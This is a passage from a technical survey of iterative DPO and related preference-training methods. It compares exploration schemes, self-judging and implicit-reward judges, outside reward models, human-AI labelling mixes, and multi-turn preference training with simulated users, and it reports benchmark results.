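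*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, June 2026) extends exploration to circular preferences, which no single set of scores can represent. With such preferences there may be no best response, so training looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time once the KL penalty is included. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a standard iterative method can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. The proof uses a rare response that the model cannot discover by generalising from others.

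Their own method changes two parts of each training round. An added likelihood term on the policy's own recent responses keeps each update close to the previous policy. A second policy, the explorer, then searches for responses on which the existing comparisons leave the most uncertainty. This search takes too much computation for a full language model, so the practical version, DENPO, approximates it.

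Nan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and averaged the results over three runs. INPO is an earlier method for the same game that samples only from its current policy.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, step size eight times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
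| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO's best version beat INPO's by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. But at the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO, and XPO, which also explores deliberately, did worse. DENPO's main advantage was stability at much larger step sizes, which may come from the likelihood term rather than the explorer. The theoretical case for exploration is strong, but this experiment does not show how much it contributes in practice.

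### Iterative DPO and online reinforcement learning

Semi-online training makes iterative DPO similar to reinforcement learning, because with shorter rounds DPO trains on almost the same responses as PPO or GRPO and differs mainly in its loss. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, online DPO led GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 4 on Arena-Hard. In Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, on-policy DPO did better than PPO when the best responses were far from the starting model's usual ones. These mixed results are consistent with Lambert's reading of the wider literature, that DPO performs slightly worse but is a good place to start.

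A practical reason to choose DPO is that it usually needs less memory than GRPO. Each DPO update uses only two responses per prompt, while GRPO usually trains on a larger group. Less frequent refreshes also let many machines generate responses in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the discarded responses by pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, but this worked no better than a single random pair.

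Developers who use both preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks have to choose the order. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on chat alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Further training on mathematics raised Math500 accuracy to 54.7% and the Arena-Hard score from 50.4% to 62.3%. In the opposite order, the model kept its chat gains but ended with only 33.3% on Math500. Training on both at once gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1% on Arena-Hard. These results support the common practice of doing preference training first, or mixing the two.

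## Who should judge the new responses in each round?

Each round of iterative DPO produces thousands of unjudged responses. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 419 seconds per comparison for long answers. At that rate, judging one pair for each of the 20,000 prompts in a round like Dong and colleagues' would take about 2,300 hours. Casual replies are quicker to judge, but most developers still use a model to judge them.

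| Judge | How its judgement becomes a pair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | Annotators choose between two responses | Seconds to minutes of paid work per pair |
| Reward model | The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair | Preference data for training it, then one quick pass per response |
| External AI judge | It compares two responses or scores each one, usually after writing out its reasons | Generating text for every judgement |
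| The model itself | A prompt asks it to score its own responses, often several times | Generating text for every judgement, but no second model |
| Implicit reward | The responses whose probability DPO has raised most and least form the pair | Two quick passes per response |

A pass is one run of a model over a finished text, which is much faster than writing new text.

### Reusing the reward inside a DPO model

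Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested whether a model that has been through DPO can label its own new responses. The model's implicit reward, which is high for responses that DPO has made more likely, can carry the preferences in the original training pairs over to responses that no one has judged. Their method, DICE, repeats the following steps:

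1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where π_{t−1} is the current policy, π_{t−2} is the reference model from its last DPO training, and |y| is the response's length in characters.

3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
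4. Add some of the original preference pairs, because the implicit reward is an imperfect judge.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as the new reference model.

The length penalty α is necessary because the implicit reward strongly favours long responses. Without it, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the value of α that brought this difference closest to zero. With α = 0.023, the preferred responses were on average 21 characters shorter. At that setting, a response 100 characters longer than another needs an implicit reward 2.3 higher to get the same score. The search only re-sorts responses that already have scores, so it requires no extra training runs.

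The experiment used two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues tested DICE against further DPO on the original pairs, and against prompting the model to score its own responses from 0 to 5.

| Source of the pairs | Round | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
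| None (starting model) | – | 12.7% | 10.2% | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| Original pairs | 1 | 13.4% | 14.1% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| Original pairs | 2 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Prompted self-judging | 1 | 15.4% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Prompted self-judging | 2 | 14.1% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 28.0% |
| DICE | 1 | 19.0% | 18.2% | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| DICE | 2 | 20.7% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 39.1% |

AlpacaEval 2 figures in this section are length-controlled unless stated otherwise. DICE had the best result in every column, but much of its lead came from the length penalty. After one round of training on new pairs only, Zephyr scored 13.3% using the implicit reward without a penalty, worse than with prompted self-judging. The penalty raised this to 18.9%, but doubling it cut the average response to 876 characters and the score to 14.4%. Adding original pairs helped less, raising the best score over two rounds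 from 18.9% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 26.9% to 27.6% for Llama.

The same search gave α = 0 for prompted self-judging, so it did not need a length penalty. Its weakness may have been its coarse scale. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 can't separate responses that are all fairly good, whereas the implicit reward almost never produces a tie.

A third round made both methods worse. DICE fell to 14.0% for Zephyr and 20.6% for Llama, and self-judging fell to 14.0% for Zephyr and 16.9% for Llama. Every round used the same prompts, which Chen and colleagues think may have contributed to the drop.

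Chen and colleagues compared judges' labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, but did not train a chatbot with a separate reward model. The implicit reward's labels matched GPT-4o's on 69.8% of pairs. A separate reward model, trained from the same starting model on the same preference data, matched on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs matched on 65.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. A model's implicit reward may therefore be a good way to judge that model's responses, though Chen and colleagues note that separate reward models do better on a wider range of tasks when they have enough data.

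### Models that score their own responses

Prompted self-judging became popular in January 2024, when Yuan, Pang and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 good human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge. The model scored responses out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. In each round it wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied.

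Yuan and colleagues used the same model as chatbot and judge, hoping that it would improve at both. Its agreement with human rankings rose over two rounds, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, without any new judging examples. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected for length, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. However, its average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so some of the gain may reflect the evaluator's bias towards long answers. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

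*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) directly trained a model's ability to judge responses. In each round, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged each response 11 times, or 385,000 judgements in total. The same model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing its own judgements of a response to choose the more accurate one. DPO trained the model on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of responses. To control length, each response pair used the shortest of the high-scoring responses as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring responses as the rejected one.

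| AlpacaEval 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With a meta-judge as well | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The meta-judge added 4 points by the fourth round. On Arena-Hard it added only 1.8, which is within the margin of error. It also became biased after one round of training, choosing the judgement with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge's average score then rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

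Small models can have this problem from the start. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B gave about 80% of responses a score of 4 out of 5. If the scores were independent, four responses to the same prompt would all get a 4 about 41% of the time and provide no preference pair. Instead of using a judge, they ask the model for one response that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves a lower score, and treat the first as preferred. The lower score rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so that the responses in each pair become harder to tell apart. They report a 34.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The method relies on the model to write a worse response on request, and no one checks each pair.

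Self-judging adds no information from outside the model, so its success needs an explanation. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which a response's reward is its own log-probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current policy π_t as the reference model, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them, so three responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This helps if the model's most likely response is also its best, but otherwise it reinforces a mistake. A judging prompt can add more, because a model may recognise a fault in a finished answer that it did not avoid while writing.

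### When preferred and rejected responses grow too alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured another limit of self-judging over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. As the model improved, its worst responses improved too, and the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

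This matters because DPO learns from the difference between the two responses. Let h_w and h_l be the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \rVert \;\le\; C\, \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

The left side is the size of the directional part of DPO's gradient, so the training steps shrink towards zero as the representations converge. C can differ from pair to pair, so we can't tell from the bound how soon learning stops. In the paper's experiment, the win rate was still rising in the fourth round.

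Their remedy takes responses from older and newer versions of the model:

1. The current model and the initial SFT model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best response becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
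4. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred response, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

Each round requires two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-judging.

| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary self-judging | 4 | 19.9% | 8.8% |
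| With rejected responses from the initial model | 4 | 25.7% | 13.4% |
| With the future model as well | 2 | 27.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the older rejected responses. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that fresh responses matter most when the loss lowers the probability of a rejected response, but the preferred responses here were still fresh, and the initial model was only a few rounds old. The result also fits delta learning, in which a model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. The benefit varied between models. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.5% to 34.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 35.6% to 38.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it barely changed for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

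### Does an outside judge do better?

The most direct comparison of judges comes from Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds of 4,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The outside judge was Skywork-Reward 8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results.

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
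|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judging | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Skywork-Reward | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Self-judging and implicit reward, trained to agree | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward did better than prompted self-judging. Skywork-Reward did slightly better than either. The model's two internal judges disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as would be expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loss that penalises disagreement and ran DPO only on pairs where both judges preferred the same response. The fourth row shows the results of this method.

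The fourth row differs from the others in more than the judge. Zhou and colleagues relabelled the pairs at every training step, combined several judging prompts and added a length penalty in the last round. When they repeated that round without the agreement loss or without the filter, the score dropped by only 2 to 2.5 points. The final responses were also longer, at 1,941 characters compared with 1,291 for the model trained with Skywork-Reward.

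Wang and colleagues also tried AutoJ 13B, a language model built for evaluation, as an outside judge. In ordinary self-rewarding training, replacing the model's own judgements with AutoJ's raised the final Arena-Hard score from 8.8% to 13.8% but left AlpacaEval 2 almost unchanged. When training used responses from older and newer versions of the model, AutoJ raised Arena-Hard from 14.6% to 22.4% but lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 27.9% to 19.9%. This last model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 35.4% before correcting for length, so it probably wrote very long answers.

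A larger judge can be the wrong choice. Meta-Rewarding also tested Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the chatbot, as the judge. After one round, the chatbot's score fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, while the version that judged itself reached 27.9%. The researchers suspect that Starling's preference for long responses caused the drop.

### Does accuracy on test pairs predict the result?

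Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark of pairs in which the better response is known. This helps rule out bad judges. On RewardBench, for example, Mistral 7B was right about 50% of the time when prompted to judge, no better than chance. Its implicit reward was more accurate, and using it as the judge also produced a better chatbot.

Accuracy is a less reliable guide for choosing among reasonable judges. After four rounds of meta-rewarding, the judge's choices matched GPT-4's on 57.4% of pairs of Llama's responses, barely more than the original Llama model's 56.0%. Yet training on the judge's choices had raised the chatbot's win rate by 14 points.

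One reason is that benchmarks and training use different kinds of response pairs. A training pair usually contains the best and worst of several samples, which are easier to rank than two random responses. The meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 64.5% of the pairs it had picked as the best and worst of seven responses. Training pairs also come from a single model, while many benchmark pairs come from different models or from people. A judge that can tell a strong model's answers from a weak one's may not be able to rank two similar answers from the same model.

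A judge's accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose two judges are each right on 70% of pairs, but one makes random mistakes and the other's mistakes all favour the longer response. The random mistakes pull the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while the length-biased ones add up and make the model wordier every round. Length is the bias researchers correct most often, but style can mislead judges just as much. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a judge can notice small differences in content despite a misleading style. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Skywork reward model was right only 46.6% of the time on this part, where guessing would score 50%.

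Developers can learn more about a judge by testing it on the current policy's responses and checking whether its mistakes follow a pattern. This is worth doing because correcting a single bias in the implicit reward added 5.6 points after one round in the DICE experiment.

### Sending only some pairs to a better judge

Human and AI labels can work about equally well, according to a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues that Yuan and colleagues cite. AI labels are weaker for specialised tasks or a particular company's needs, so some researchers use them for easy pairs and ask people to judge the rest.

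Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two datasets, one of preferences about helpful and harmless replies and one of summaries:

1. An AI judge labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The researchers rank the pairs by how far the reward model's scores support the AI judge's label. Labels near the bottom are likely to be wrong.
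4. They reverse the labels at the very bottom automatically and ask people to label pairs just above them.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels most likely to be right, and the cycle repeats.

The labels became about as accurate as full human annotation with 6–7% of the usual human effort. Chatbots trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labelled data. The method also selects which pairs to use, so this result doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones. The first step requires a judge with a rough grasp of the task, so Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have users check a small sample of the most confident labels before going further.

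A stronger AI judge can replace people. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, but it writes a long chain of reasoning before each verdict, so it is too slow to judge every response during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues use a quick reward model for most pairs and send the judge only those that look unlike the reward model's training data. They treat this uncertainty separately from close calls on which people disagree, since a better judge can't settle those. Their method produced more accurate labels and a better chatbot than sending the judge the same number of random pairs. The experiment used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but the method works on pairs, so it should also suit iterative DPO.

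It is harder to tell when a prompted AI judge needs help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge weaker than the model it oversees should ask for guidance when it needs it, but notes that language models report their uncertainty unreliably. Another option is to use several reward models. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* warns that relying on one risks overfitting to it, and proposes a method that learns during training which of several to consult.

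### When similar judges train and test the model

Most of the results above use GPT-4 or a closely related model as the evaluator, and similar models often influenced the training too. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels that shaped DICE's implicit reward, and GPT-4 Turbo then judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to select the examples that trained their model to judge, and to evaluate the finished chatbots. A model that has learned GPT-4's preferences can score higher on these tests even if users would not notice an improvement.

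A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. When a model compares only its own responses, this bias can't favour one model over another, but it may favour the model's most typical answers. The risk is greater in Wang and colleagues' method, where the current model scores its own responses against those of an older version, some of which may lose because they sound different.

Using an evaluator from another company is a partial check. Chen and colleagues used Mistral Large as the judge for Arena-Hard, and DICE still raised the Llama model's score from 22.3% to 39.1%. The Zephyr result is less independent because Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral model.

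Human evaluation is a stronger check, but few of these studies include it. Yuan and colleagues compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that the later versions did better. A win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points with 50 prompts and about 5 points with 400. At 419 seconds each, 400 comparisons would take about 47 hours, or 2% of the time needed to label a full round of 20,000 pairs by hand.

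## Should a preference judge a single reply or a whole conversation?

Most of the judges described so far, human or machine, compared two replies to the same conversation history. This measures how good a reply looks at that moment, but not how the conversation turns out. In experiments on tasks that take several turns, signals that account for later turns have mostly worked better, and looking a few turns ahead seems to give much of the benefit. However, nearly all of these experiments simulate users with language models, and an unrealistic simulation can eliminate the gain.

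In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. Of the people who ask this, 60% want a firm yolk and 40% want a runny one. A correct answer scores 1 point, and an extra exchange subtracts 0.1.

| First reply | What happens next | Users who get the right time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten minutes." | The user boils the egg | 60% | 0.6 |
| "Do you want the yolk firm or runny?" | The user answers, and the chatbot gives the matching time | 100% | 0.9 |

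An annotator who sees only the first replies compares an answer with a question that contains no information, and will probably prefer the answer. Training on that preference with DPO makes the model less likely to ask. But asking would be the worse choice if 95% of users wanted a firm yolk, because the immediate answer would score 0.95 and the question would still score 0.9.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly know which reply is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. The three main ways to supply that information are to simulate what follows each reply, compare whole conversations, or compare matching segments of them.

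### Scoring a reply by what follows it

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) judges a reply by looking one exchange ahead. It uses short factual questions to which human annotators had given one or more correct answers. When a question had several answers, this was often because it was ambiguous.

1. The model writes six clarifying questions.
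2. For each correct answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to the clarifying question.
3. The model answers each simulated user.
4. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted.
5. DPO trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring questions.

The DPO loss stays the same, and only the labels change. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same pairs with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model trained on single replies. The table shows F1 between the system's answers and the answers users wanted.

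| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, labels from the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, labels from the simulated outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Outcome labels beat the reward model's labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Part of this lead may come from the correct answers, which were used to produce the outcome labels but were not given to the reward model.

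Deciding when to ask proved harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on pairs that included direct answers, breaking ties in favour of answering. The resulting model scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for a version that asked equally often but at random.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ACT, a method that trains models to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. It starts from conversations in which the assistant did one or the other. The original reply is the preferred response, and a stronger model writes a rejected response that does the opposite. During training, the current policy also writes its own reply. If the policy makes the wrong choice, its reply becomes the rejected response. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation until the policy answers. The whole simulated exchange becomes the preferred response if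 the final answer is good, and the rejected response if it is poor. The loss is again ordinary DPO.

In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities without specifying a year, and the table of accounts covered two. The SFT model gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year the user meant, then correctly gave the 2018 figure. The next table shows F1 after training on 50 conversations about financial data of this kind.

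| Training | All final answers | Answers after a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO, a stronger model's replies over a weaker one's | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| ACT without the policy's own replies | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT with its own replies but no simulation | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Simulation added 7.1 points after a clarifying question but only 1.7 overall. The right-hand column is less precise because each model chose when to ask, so each answered a different set of questions. ACT also relies on the dataset to be labelled correctly for when a question was needed, which Chen and colleagues call a faulty assumption for some datasets.

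### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to open-ended tasks such as writing a document. Let x be the conversation so far, y a candidate reply and f a simulated continuation. The reply's score is the average reward over continuations:

$$Q(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

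R_task measures the final result, such as whether the code runs. The middle term penalises long conversations, and R_judge is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. GPT-4o mini played the user, with a goal hidden from the assistant. For DPO, the higher-scoring reply at each turn became the preferred response. In the online version, the model under training also took part in the simulations, so the scores reflected its current behaviour.

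| Llama 3.1 8B | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model. In absolute terms, online DPO gained between 1.8 and 4 points. They also varied the number of future turns they simulated, from zero to three. Simulating future turns generally improved document editing, and two turns gave a good balance between the benefit and the amount of simulation required. The same reward worked less well with no simulated turns, which is the paper's clearest evidence that later turns mattered.

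In a study where 201 participants each wrote a document over at least eight turns, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the starting model. Some participants complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. The study did not include a model trained on single-reply preferences, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

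Training can also make a model ask for clarification it doesn't need. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the starting model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Comparing whole conversations

A judge can instead read two finished conversations and choose the better one. The simplest way to train on this choice is to add up DPO's implicit rewards over all the replies in each conversation:

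$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \hat r(x_t^w, y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \hat r(x_t^l, y_t^l)\Big)$$

Here x_t is the history before reply y_t, and T_w and T_l are the numbers of replies in the preferred and rejected conversations. The histories include the user's messages, but the loss doesn't train the model to produce them. ETO, a method from 2024, uses this loss.

Shani and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. In their method, MTPO, the policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which is better. A second model estimates Q(x, y), the chance that a conversation continuing from reply y will beat another by the same policy, minus a KL penalty. The update is

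$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta\, Q(x,y)}$$

where η is the step size and α the strength of the penalty. A reply that looks weak but tends to lead to a winning conversation has a high Q and becomes more likely. Shani and colleagues proved that the exact version of this method converges to a Nash equilibrium.

One experiment compared RLHF on whole conversations with RLHF on single replies, using a chatbot teacher and a simulated student who had a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. The model trained on whole conversations won 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. A variant of MTPO won 72% and 95% against the same single-reply baseline, but that comparison also changes the algorithm.

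Simulated continuations may not always help. For another baseline, Shani and colleagues played out both conversations for each pair of replies and labelled the pair by which conversation ended better. RLHF on these labels won only 48.5% of comparisons with RLHF on single-reply judgements, according to a smaller judge. They suggest that estimates of how a conversation will end become biased as the policy changes. ACT and the online version of CollabLLM avoid this by simulating with the current policy, so generating continuations with the current policy may matter as much as generating responses with it.

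### Comparing matching segments

Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies and one of them offends the user. Comparing whole conversations penalises all ten. The better conversation may also have gone well because the other speaker behaved differently. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, reduced both problems by training on only part of each conversation:

1. Take a conversation in which the model scored below 7 out of 10 for achieving its goal, and have GPT-4o find the reply where it went wrong.
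2. Restart from just before that reply and sample five new continuations.
3. Keep the best one if it scores higher than the original. Otherwise, discard the conversation.
4. Have GPT-4o select the part of the new continuation that made the difference, and take the same number of replies from the original.

If the segments start at reply e and contain k replies each, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1} \big[\hat r(x_t^w, y_t^w) - \hat r(x_t^l, y_t^l)\big]\Big)$$

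With k = 1 this is ordinary DPO. The segments need the same number of replies because, in Ma and colleagues' derivation, every reply's reward includes the same unknown constant, β log Z. If one segment had five replies and the other three, two of these constants would be left uncancelled in the margin.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,019 pairs and tested on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations such as negotiations. Its relationship scores run from −5 to 5.

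| Training | Goal, partner is a copy | Relationship, partner is a copy | Goal, partner is GPT-4o | Relationship, partner is GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| DPO on one reply | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO on whole conversations | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| SDPO on segments | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

Most of the improvement over DPO came from using more than one reply. When the model talked to copies of itself, training on fixed segments of three replies gave a goal score of 8.40, and segments of five gave 8.34. Segments chosen by GPT-4o gave 8.56, although 89% of them also had three replies. When the rejected segment was longer than the preferred one, the model could no longer hold a conversation.

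The differences between SDPO and ETO are small, and each score comes from a single test run. Locating the mistake is also partly subjective. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples and, on average, judged GPT-4o's choice correct in 27, wrong in 2 and ambiguous in the rest.

### Combining model-made and expert preferences

Annotators can also judge single replies while talking to the model themselves, which gives them more context than a transcript does. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) used such judgements as the second of two signals in training Eeyore, an 8-billion-parameter model that plays a person with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. Each simulated patient has a profile of symptoms and circumstances.

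After fine-tuning on 3,042 real conversations, the model followed its profiles so well that two samples rarely differed clearly in quality. The researchers therefore generated one reply from the correct profile and another from a copy with 30% of its details changed. They kept a pair if GPT-4o rated the first reply as more faithful to its profile and the second was reasonably likely under the correct profile. This left 1,933 of 4,778 pairs for a first stage of DPO.

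For the second stage, ten mental health professionals chatted with the resulting model and chose between two replies at each turn. Their 317 judgements yielded 250 usable pairs for another round of DPO, with the first-stage model as the reference. The first stage trained the model to follow a profile, and the experts' choices then improved how realistic it sounded.

Fifteen other experts rated Eeyore above two systems based on GPT-4o on all five measures, including natural language and subtle emotion, though not every difference was statistically significant. An automatic interviewer gave all three systems nearly the same scores. Liu and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much the experts' preferences added, or whether the order of the stages mattered.

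### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users are often too helpful. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that chatbots succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered information and stayed patient after mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap in behaviour.

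Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how this affects training. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant on AI judges' scores for whole conversations, varying only the simulated user. One kind was a model told to role-play a user. The other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The table shows each trained assistant's win rate against the original assistant, on the benchmark WildBench and in a study with 283 people.

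| Simulated user | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model with assigned personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People saw no overall improvement in the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator. Using a larger role-playing simulator did not help significantly on WildBench, while using a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. The assistant trained with the basic simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, so it had partly adapted to the basic simulator's unrealistic behaviour.

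This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing model but improved people's ratings. However, CollabLLM trained a larger assistant on document writing, the task in its user study, and scored each reply instead of giving the whole conversation one reward. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes, much as a reward model must stay accurate.

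### Credit and cost

Comparing alternative replies at every turn would show which reply earned a conversation's reward, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with each turn. Four candidate replies at each of five turns give 4⁵, or 1,024, paths. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional support chatbots, avoids this branching by combining an immediate reward for each reply with the total reward over the rest of the conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards the conversation and also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The chatbot learns from these notes during training but doesn't see them when it talks to users. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), reports that one method for tutoring and recommendation estimates each turn's contribution to the reward about as well as a specially trained model, using a fraction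 of the computation.

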